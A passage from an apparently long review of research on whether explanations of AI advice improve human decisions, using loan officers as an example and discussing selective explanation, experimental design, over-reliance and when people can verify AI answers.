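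But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the confidence interval (3 to 10) overlaps with the one for the real highlights (7 to 13). Part of the benefit may have come from something other than the choice of words, such as closer reading. The contrast is also between tasks, which a designer can handle by choosing one display for each task. It doesn't establish that choosing separately for each case would work better.

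Guo and colleagues also note that explanations have brought no clear benefit on average. Supporters of selection can read this as gains and losses cancelling out, as in the third row of the table. But the average would look the same if explanations had no effect in most cases, and then selecting them wouldn't help either.

### Why not correct the advice instead?

A more basic problem is that a selector that can detect harmful explanations may also be able to detect wrong advice, since explanations often do harm by making wrong advice convincing. It could then correct or withhold the advice, which would help the officer more than hiding the explanation.

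In the worked example, suppose the harmful 30% are exactly the cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. The explanation is then merely persuasive, because people follow right advice 80% of the time instead of 70%, and wrong advice 45% of the time instead of 30%. A perfect selector raises accuracy to 77% by hiding the explanation when the advice is wrong. If there are only two possible decisions, the selector could instead reverse the advice in those cases and be right every time, without any officer.

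The comparison is closer for an imperfect selector. If it is right with probability *q* and reverses the advice whenever it predicts harm, the reversed advice has accuracy *q*, which exceeds the officer's 0.655 + 0.115*q* when *q* is above about 74%. Between 61% and 74%, the selector is reliable enough to choose the display but not to overrule the AI system. Even in this narrow range, the system could use the selector's predictions in other ways, such as by warning the officer.

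Feng and Boyd-Graber anticipated a version of this problem. In their quiz experiments, they compared selective explanation with a simpler aid that suggested answering only when the AI's current guess was probably right. They report that selection did better, which is some evidence that their selector did more than pass on the AI system's confidence.

A stronger reply is that some useful signals are about the officer rather than the advice. When two officers receive the same application and the same advice, the selector has the same information about that advice in both cases. If a bar chart helps one officer and misleads the other, correcting the advice can't replace choosing a display for each.

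Expertise is one such signal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI system's information on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to what a person already knows. The marginal value can be close to zero for an expert even when the same information helps a novice. The argument is about AI assistance in general, but it applies to explanations too. For example, a chart that teaches a new officer something may only take up an experienced officer's time.

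Haste is another reason to choose what to show. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and reward implies that an officer in a hurry will skip a page of written reasons but might still check one highlighted figure. Horvitz (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied similar reasoning to screens at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. He proposed estimating the expected value of displaying a piece of information and using such estimates to control how much people see when they must decide quickly.

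A person's past decisions can also guide the choice of what to show. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests directing people's attention to information that the AI's predictions reflect but human decisions don't. For example, if a bank's officers consistently overlook recent changes in an applicant's debts, the explanation could start with those changes. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this idea to single predictions with a new explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, which shows how each fact affects the value the prediction adds to the person's own judgement.

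Feng and Boyd-Graber's selector combined 14 hand-designed features. Four described the player: accuracy, how early the player tended to answer, average score, and how far that score fell short of what ideal timing would have earned. Six described the AI's guesses and its confidence in them, and four described the highlights. The selector's overall success therefore doesn't show how much the information about the player contributed.

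Suppose the worked example is about differences between people instead of cases, so that explanations help 70% of officers and harm 30%, by the same amounts as before. A bank that knew which officers were in each group would reach 77% accuracy without knowing whether any particular piece of advice was right. It could use a fixed setting for each officer, and would need a selector that runs on every application only to respond to signals that change from case to case, such as haste.

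Learning the right setting takes data, however. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in one officer's accuracy requires roughly 300 decisions with explanations and 300 without, all with known outcomes. Beating the 61% threshold would take fewer decisions. But officers gain experience while the bank collects the data, so a setting that suited them at the start may be wrong by the end. A system that keeps records of each officer's weaknesses could also use those records to steer decisions as well as to improve them.

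## How experiments compare no, full and selective explanation

A bank needs an experiment to find out whether choosing which explanations to show would help its officers. Researchers give groups of people the same kind of decision with different displays, called conditions. The choice of conditions determines which questions the experiment can answer.

### What each condition isolates

A no-AI group is the baseline for measuring the effect of advice, and an advice-only group is the baseline for measuring what explanations add. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both. They showed 102 people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People with no AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw a simulated AI's advice 68%, and those who also saw explanations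 74%. The advice therefore accounted for 22 of the 28 points gained, and the explanations for 6. Without the advice-only group, all 28 points could have been credited to the explanations.

The simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals, so someone who copied every recommendation would have done slightly better than the average person with explanations. Without an AI-alone condition, researchers can mistake copying for good judgement. In a yes-or-no task, this condition needs no participants because researchers can score the AI's advice on the same cases.

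Feng and Boyd-Graber included an AI-alone condition because their quiz AI was about as accurate as expert players, so an amateur could score well by following its suggestions. In this condition, a rule called Autopilot used the AI's confidence to decide when to answer. Another group of players saw Autopilot's suggestions as their only explanation. They scored below AI alone, so they cannot have copied the suggestions exactly, but we can't tell from this how much the other groups copied.

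Experiments need to include random selection because a selector could improve decisions even if it chose badly. It shows less than full explanation does, and it varies the display from case to case, which may keep people alert. Either change could help by itself. A random selector makes both changes but ignores the person and the case. If people do equally well with it, the original selector's choices were no more helpful than random ones.

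*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) includes a related control. Some participants saw the AI's answer contrasted with the answer that software predicted they would give, while others saw it contrasted with a random alternative. Both groups followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw a one-sided explanation, so basing the contrast on a predicted answer made no difference on that measure.

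Feng and Boyd-Graber's random selector drew a new configuration for each question, while their trained selector came to show some explanations more often than others. The two groups therefore differed both in which explanations they usually saw and in how well the display suited the question. A selector that had only learned to highlight words in every question might have beaten the random one. A stricter control would shuffle the trained selector's choices for each player among the questions, so that each configuration appeared exactly as often as before but was no longer matched to the question.

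The best fixed configuration is another useful comparison, since a bank could adopt it without a selector. Feng and Boyd-Graber let their selector choose from 20 configurations but tested only three as fixed policies: showing everything, showing Autopilot alone and, for amateurs, showing nothing. They left out the others to limit the number of conditions.

### Which conditions the direct tests included

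Besides Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz and Lai and colleagues' film reviews, two later studies test selective display directly. In *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), people traded shares for 60 simulated days with the help of a price prediction. De Jong and colleagues (2025) showed people part of an AI's solution to a problem. The table's row for the De Jong study follows the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), which mentions three conditions.

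| Test | No AI | Advice only | Full explanation | Selective explanation | Random selection | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Boyd-Graber, crowdworkers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and Boyd-Graber, experts | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lai and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| De Jong and colleagues | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

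Lai and colleagues compared the full set of highlights with a selected set, in which some words were greyed out. They did not compare either set with the recommendation alone, so their experiments cannot show whether either one helps. They also had no group for which the software greyed out words at random. That control matters because even random highlights helped people in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

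Feng and Boyd-Graber dropped the advice-only condition for the experts, who were volunteers playing for fun, because they had promised them explanations. They argue that this shouldn't affect their results, since one of their earlier studies had already made the comparison. But they also say that, unlike that study, this one constantly displayed the AI's current guess, so the earlier study's baseline was not the same as the advice-only condition.

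Fukuchi and Yamada compared the most complete set of human groups. One group saw explanations only for the AI's most probable prediction, a simple fixed rule for selection. However, the researchers recruited the trained selector's group after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. They selected explanations at random only to collect training data from 99 extra participants.

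### Accuracy and the share of wrong advice

For yes-or-no decisions, the earlier accuracy formula can be written with *p*, as before, for the AI's accuracy, *a* for the share of right advice that people follow and *o* for the over-reliance rate:

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

People who copy everything have *a* = *o* = 1, so their accuracy equals *p*. But a group can match the AI's accuracy without copying everything. If *p* is 0.8 and people follow 90% of the AI's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, their accuracy is also 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Researchers therefore have to report *a* and *o* alongside accuracy.

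Researchers often oversample a model's errors, meaning that they show people a larger share of wrong advice than the model normally gives. Without oversampling, a session of 20 decisions with an 85% accurate model would contain only about three errors, too few to measure *o* well. But oversampling changes the weights in the formula, and therefore the apparent benefit of an explanation.

In a hypothetical example, an explanation makes people more sceptical of all advice, which lowers *o* from 50% to 35% but also lowers *a* from 90% to 85%.

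| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| 85% | 84% | 82% | −2 points |

People behave identically in both rows, but the explanation helps in one and hurts in the other. It has no net effect when the AI's accuracy is 75%.

Lai and colleagues' model was right about 85.2% of the reviews in its test set, but they chose the reviews they showed people so that it was right about only half of them. Given the reliance rates they report, the 7.2-point gain from selected highlights in their second experiment would be about 3.2 points at the model's ordinary accuracy. Even that estimate assumes that people would follow the model's advice at the same rates if errors were rarer, but they would probably become less watchful.

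Fukuchi and Yamada dealt with this by running the whole comparison twice, over one period when the model was right 75% of the time and another when it was right a third of the time, which is chance level for its three possible answers. The policies ranked differently in the two periods, which a single mixed sample would have hidden. The formula doesn't apply to their study because traders chose how many shares to buy or sell. It also doesn't apply to the quiz, which had many possible answers and rewarded speed.

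### Choices that change the result

Lai and colleagues gave each participant only one condition. This stops one display from influencing how people use the next, but it takes more participants because people differ so much in skill. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), each participant planned routes on several maps and received equal numbers of good, medium and bad explanations, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across all three. This design is riskier for comparing no, full and selective explanation, because someone who has just seen full explanations in 20 cases has learned something about the model and will use that knowledge when shown only the advice.

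The choice of test items can affect an experiment's result. In their first experiment, Lai and colleagues showed everyone the same 20 reviews to reduce random variation, and participants' mistakes clustered on two of them. In the second, they used both those 20 reviews and a random draw for each person, and selected highlights improved accuracy only with the random draws. Fukuchi and Yamada's participants all traded shares in the same company, so their results depend on two stretches of price history, however many people took part.

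Asking people for a first judgement before they see the advice can change how they use it, as it did in the apartment experiments, but the effect is not reliable. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, people who made their own decision before seeing a contrastive explanation still followed wrong advice about as often as those with one-sided explanations. The researchers suspect that people find an explanation of why their own choice was worse especially persuasive. Fukuchi and Yamada asked for a first order every day, so their results may not apply to a screen that shows everything at once.

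The effect of extra preparation can be mistaken for an effect of the display. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, people in the selective conditions marked relevant words in ten reviews before the task, while the control group went straight to the task. The selective groups worked somewhat faster, but not significantly so. This trend disappeared in the second experiment, where nobody did the marking, and the researchers attributed the earlier difference to practice.

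Pay and time both matter. The bonus in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the effect of pay, and Fukuchi and Yamada promised extra pay to the top performers, which may have encouraged bold trades. In Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz, clues appeared word by word, and a right answer was worth 0.3 points halfway through a question but only 0.05 at the end. Time spent reading can lower the score in such a game, which puts full explanation at a disadvantage it wouldn't have with a loan officer who can take ten minutes over a file.

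Many interesting questions in this field are about interactions, such as whether an explanation helps new officers more than experienced ones, and testing these takes far more data than a simple comparison. By the earlier estimate, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% takes about 600 decisions. To test whether the rise is 10 points larger for new officers, researchers must compare two such differences, each measured on half the data. This makes the variance of the result four times as large, so the test takes about 2,400 decisions. If the rise is only 5 points larger, the test takes about 9,600.

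The existing tests are small by this standard. Feng and Boyd-Graber had 20 crowdworkers for five conditions, or about four people in each if the groups were equal. Lai and colleagues had about 40 per condition. Fukuchi and Yamada report groups of 31 to 41, but the groups in their first experiment add up to 291 people, more than the 242 they say finished it. Collecting many answers from each person doesn't make up for having few people. Buçinca and colleagues' test of whether explanations improved accuracy seems to treat about 2,000 answers as independent, though they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom saw the advice alone. This makes the 6-point gain look more certain than it is.

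A selector that learns during the experiment also needs time. In Feng and Boyd-Graber's expert tournament of 144 questions, the selector's preferences did not settle until about question 60, and the crowdworkers answered only 60 questions in total. In the high-accuracy trading scenario, the selector's group was behind a simpler policy until day 16 and then overtook it, so results from only the first two weeks of trading would have favored the simpler policy.

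### Proxy tasks and stated preferences

Researchers can save money by giving people a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's decision, or by asking which explanations they trust and prefer. Buçinca and colleagues used their photographs of meals to check whether these methods lead to the same conclusions as studying real decisions. They compared two kinds of explanation, one showing four meals that the AI classed as similar and the other listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

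In the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, either similar meals or an ingredient list, then predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In the real task, where people judged the fat content themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and people also trusted the AI more when it gave them. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. When it was right, they did about equally well with either kind.

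A designer who used the proxy task would have found no difference in performance, and one who asked people about the real task would have picked the explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task misleads because people can't do it without studying the explanations, which they can ignore when making a real decision. The song-recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues has the same weakness. The meal experiments used a simulated AI and only two kinds of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

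They also found that watching people closely can change what they do. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations.

Other studies have found that people's ratings don't always match their performance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested displays that push people to think before they accept advice. Among its 199 participants, the designs that most reduced over-reliance got the worst ratings. In the route-planning study, people consistently rated better explanations as more helpful, but how much those explanations shortened their routes varied from map to map.

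### A test that could decide

None of the four direct tests could settle whether a bank should show advice only, a full explanation or a selective one. An experiment that could settle this would need the following features.

1. Chance assigns loan officers to six groups at the same time: no AI, advice only, full explanation, the best fixed configuration from a pilot study, selective explanation, and the selector's choices in shuffled order. The researchers score AI alone on the same cases.
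2. Officers decide real past applications for which the bank knows whether the borrower repaid, with advice from a current model that the report names and dates.
3. Each officer gets a separate random draw of applications. The draw oversamples AI errors, and the researchers report *a* and *o*, then use the formula to calculate accuracy at the model's normal error rate. A smaller run at that normal rate checks whether officers still behave the same way.
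4. The selector trains on other officers and other applications, and the researchers freeze it before the test begins. If the bank plans to let it learn on the job, the mistakes it makes while learning count against it.
5. All groups get the same practice, pay and time limits. A random half of each group with AI advice makes a first judgement before seeing it.
6. The main outcome, which the researchers announce in advance, is accuracy at the normal error rate. They also record the time per decision and the officers' ratings, but the ratings don't decide the result.

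The number of officers depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. In the earlier worked example, a selector that chose correctly 80% of the time raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.7%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 6,300 independent decisions per group. Decisions by the same officer are not independent, however. If each officer makes *m* decisions and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

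1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If each officer makes 40 decisions and we assume a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each group needs about 465 officers. Few banks have that many, so either several banks would have to run the test together or the test could detect only larger gains.

Selection is the right policy only if the selective group does better than every other group with AI advice, by enough to justify the selector. If the selective group beats full explanation but only ties with the shuffled group, the benefit comes from which explanations officers usually see or from variety, and the bank doesn't need to match displays to applications. If it only ties with the best fixed configuration, the bank should use that configuration for everyone. If the group given advice without explanations does as well as any other, the explanations aren't worth the officers' time.

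## When explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong

The choice between showing full explanations and showing only the advice depends partly on whether explanations help a loan officer catch wrong advice or just make all advice more convincing. The two rates in the accuracy formula, *a* and *o*, are the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow. The gap between them, *a* − *o*, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, so it can be used to separate the two effects. The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin.

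Overall accuracy can't replace this measure. If 85% of the advice is right and a fluent paragraph of reasons raises the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice by 10 points each, accuracy in a yes-or-no decision rises by 7 points even though the gap between the two rates doesn't change.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Showing people explanations did not significantly change either figure, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention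 to explanations.

Older kinds of explanation, such as rules and feature attributions, also typically don't improve people's decisions, according to evidence cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). That evidence includes a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues.

These averages are good evidence against adding explanations to every system and expecting better decisions, but much weaker evidence about any particular explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with different tasks, participants and explanations, and the results varied far more than chance would produce, so gains on some tasks may have cancelled out losses on others. The analysis also used overall performance, which doesn't reveal the gap. And because the search ended in June 2023, it can't have included many explanations written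 by language models.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, read the same studies more hopefully. They argue that people can't learn how far to trust advice without finding out whether it was right, and that most experiments didn't provide this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

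That positive estimate comes from only 24 results. None of the studies compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so some other feature of the studies may account for the difference, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Loan officers would also struggle to benefit, because their feedback comes so late.

Marusich and colleagues told all participants after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help. The 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers used in March 2025. Others also saw the model's written reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text was hard to skip because it appeared word by word and the answer buttons stayed hidden until it was complete.

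Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (*p* = 0.44), but the share of predictions that people followed did (*p* = 0.03). Written reasons led people to follow more predictions, both right and wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts also made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong. The experiment shows that feedback doesn't always make explanations useful. It doesn't refute Berger and colleagues, because every group got feedback, and 20 decisions may be too few to learn from.

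### Reasons to reject

Written reasons can also change which mistakes people make. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 people to screen 48 proposals submitted to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social-impact projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the participants were experts and 156 were not. One group had no AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a narrative explanation.

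*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the paper, which reports that recommendations alone improved decisions. Recommendations with narratives did not, although evaluators followed them more often. The extra compliance was mainly with recommendations to reject, so evaluators turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves.

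Mistakes of this kind are hard to discover in practice because nobody sees how a rejected project would have turned out, just as a bank doesn't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The experiment's standard of right and wrong is weaker than loan repayment, because a decision counts as right if it matches the expert panel's, and some of the screening criteria were subjective. In the earlier paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane and colleagues found that narratives raised compliance by 12 percentage points on those subjective criteria.

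### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested written explanations on questions with definite answers. Its 125 participants judged whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had correctly solved problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. All were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

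One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or a dual explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer.

To produce a dual explanation, the researchers gave a second model, DeepSeek V3, the problem and R1's answer, without telling it whether the answer was right. They asked it for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

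One of the problems was an integral that R1 had solved correctly. The case for the answer was a worked solution that used a symmetry of the function and then integration by parts. The case against was only a list of slips that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, with a note that this slip would give a value not among the options. A careful reader could see that it identified no actual mistake. When the answer is wrong, the case against can point out a real error if the model finds it. Dual explanations can therefore help if the better case is usually the true one and readers can tell which case is better.

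The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that people accepted, with the gap between them.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

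With the full trace, people accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as they did without it, so the gap between the two was as wide as with dual explanations. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with dual explanations, which matters most where a mistaken approval would do serious harm. The researchers conclude that only dual explanations help people tell right answers from wrong, and that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support so sharp a contrast.

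Even these differences are uncertain, because each rate comes from about 100 judgements. Dual explanations widened the gap by 14.6 points compared with seeing the answer only, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way, even if we treat every judgement as independent. A larger study could find that dual explanations help much more than this, or not at all.

The participants' ratings are another reason not to rely on asking people which explanations help. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the reasoning trace in only 56.5%. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People who felt they had understood the reasoning tended to accept the answer, right or wrong, although those who already believed an answer may also have been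 readier to call its trace helpful.

### Law questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for written explanations. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong. The table's third column counts a wrong answer as corrected only if the student also found the right one.

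| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Advice and the model's estimated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Advice and an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Advice and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanation were more accurate than the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than that of students who saw only its advice. Of those points, 16 came from following right advice more often and 8 from correcting wrong advice more often. Persuasion alone cannot explain an improvement on both. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference was large and statistically significant.

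The result may not carry over to more accurate models. If students kept following 89.2% of right advice and correcting 47.5% of wrong advice, they would do better than the model only if its accuracy was below about 81%. With a model that was 90% accurate, they would score 85%.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on RAVEN puzzles, in which people find the panel missing from a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

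In another study, 100 students solved puzzles in five groups. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with AI, which did not differ significantly from each other. Students who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities from a specialised puzzle-solving model corrected 37.5% of that model's wrong answers. It looks as if the explanations persuaded students and the probabilities led them to question wrong answers, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and the two groups solved different puzzles.

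The researchers suggest that explanations in words suit the law questions better because those questions are also in words, whereas a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. They say their studies cannot establish this, since the tasks came with different models and explanations.

One of those differences, what the explanations covered, deserves more attention than the researchers give it. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to choose an answer and explain the logic behind it. For the law questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 what each possible answer said and how it related to the argument. The law students could therefore compare the case for the recommended answer with remarks about the alternatives, much like readers of a dual explanation, while the puzzle solvers saw only the case for the recommended answer. This difference may have contributed as much to the success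 on the law questions as the verbal nature of the task did.

Another possibility is that the explanations helped students understand the questions. Some students may have been reading in a second language, since most of the researchers were based in Israel and participants were paid in shekels. The researchers required good English but didn't test it. A one-sentence paraphrase of each option could help these students follow dense legal reasoning, whether or not it exposed the AI's errors.

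### Finding the bad step

An explanation can expose an error only if people notice the step where the reasoning went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of the reasoning affects this. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each of the 50 participants looked at six solutions to one problem, one in each format, and said which step was wrong, if any.

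| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a sound solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

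Plain steps worked best on both measures. The plan-based format received the most votes, yet people missed over 40% of the errors planted in it. Participants also said the series of smaller problems was the best format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms.

Nobody in this task had to accept or reject an answer, but we can estimate what would happen if people accepted every answer whose steps they found no fault in. With plain steps, they would accept about 92% of sound solutions and no more than 5% of flawed ones, a gap of at least 87 points. With a plan, they would accept about 81% of sound solutions and up to 43% of flawed ones, a gap of at least 38 points.

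These gaps are far wider than the 21 points for reasoning traces in the false-trust study. The problems here were easier, and the solutions averaged about four steps, whereas a raw trace can run to pages. The researchers also made each planted error easy to locate. A real model may reason flawlessly from an early mistake, or leave the faulty assumption unstated.

The ranking of formats is tentative, partly because the two rates for each format are together based on at most 50 judgements. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the mix of problems in which people searched for errors also differed between formats.

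### Can people verify the answer?

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a condition that could account for much of this. As Lim and colleagues summarize it, explanations help only when people can verify the answer. An explanation of how the model reached its advice isn't enough if the reader still can't tell whether the advice is right. This differs slightly from the argument about the effort of checking, which concerns whether people will bother to check when they can.

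Verifying an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could work out the integral in the entrance exam, but someone with school calculus could follow the solution line by line and spot a wrong sign. The false-trust study chose people who couldn't solve most of the problems and described them as unable to verify the answers, but some could probably still check individual steps. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer only, 51.2% with the one-sided argument and 58.9% with the full trace.

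Several other results fit the proposal. Written reasons could not enable Marusich and colleagues' participants to verify a stranger's income from his age and education, because people with the same age and education earn different amounts. They also could not enable the MIT Solve evaluators to verify the AI's advice on subjective criteria. In both experiments, written reasons increased agreement with the AI without improving decisions. The law questions, by contrast, contained everything a student needed to check an explanation against the argument.

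*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, who compared explanations with sources on general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems in 2021. Sources can settle a factual question, unlike the model's own reasons, and they made people rely less on the wrong answers.

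The RAVEN puzzles fit the proposal less well. A student who reads that each row contains one, two and three triangles can count them, so the explanation should let the student check the answer, but accuracy didn't improve. Counting shapes while remembering several rules may be too hard, or Claude's explanations may have been too vague to check. But if researchers judge how verifiable an explanation is only after seeing whether it helped, no result could count against the proposal.

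For a loan officer, the proposal suggests replacing the usual bar chart with facts the officer can check, such as whether the applicant's reported income matches the payslips or whether the bank's policy excludes this kind of loan. Nobody can verify on the day of the decision that an applicant will repay, but explanations that point to checkable facts could expose some wrong recommendations. They would not help when every fact is right and the model has misjudged the risk.

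### Difficulty, expertise and effort

A rival account is that explanations help most when the task is hard, because people have more to gain. The hotel-review reanalysis by Guo and colleagues fits this account, and so do the maze results. But difficulty doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. The RAVEN puzzles were very hard, with unaided students right only a quarter of the time, and explanations still didn't help beyond the AI's answer alone.

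Expertise could matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person working with an AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own opinion. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With its help, people's accuracy at classifying birds rose from 81% to 90%. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% to 69%, which was still lower than the AI's.

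That finding is about AI advice in general, and experts may need explanations less than others do. In the false-trust study, people who said they knew the answer immediately judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 61.5% of the time with a dual explanation. Reading a list of possible objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct view. Few people said they knew an answer immediately, so these percentages are unreliable.

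Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from persuasive text. In the earlier paper on the MIT Solve experiment, experts were as susceptible to narratives as the other evaluators. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. The report's main message is that adding explanations to an AI prediction may do more harm than good in some situations.

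The remaining account is that the benefit depends on how willing people are to think hard. The thought-provoking displays that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On this view, the same explanation could help one officer judge the advice and lead another to stop thinking. It would also explain why making people wait for the text, as Marusich and colleagues did, didn't improve their judgement, since people can read an explanation in full without testing it.

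### Separating the accounts

Existing experiments cannot show which of these accounts is right, because they change the task, the model and the explanation together. A better test would keep the questions fixed and prepare two explanations of equal length and fluency for each answer. One would contain the steps or source passages needed to check the answer. The other would give reasons that sound just as good but leave out what the reader needs to check them. The test would include easy and hard questions and both experts and novices, and half of each group would be offered a large bonus for being right.

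| If the main cause is | Explanations widen the gap |
|---|---|
| Verification | With the checkable version, and hardly at all with the other |
| Difficulty | On hard questions, with either version |
| Expertise | In one group more than the other, with either version |
| Willingness to think hard | When the bonus is large or people enjoy thinking, with either version |

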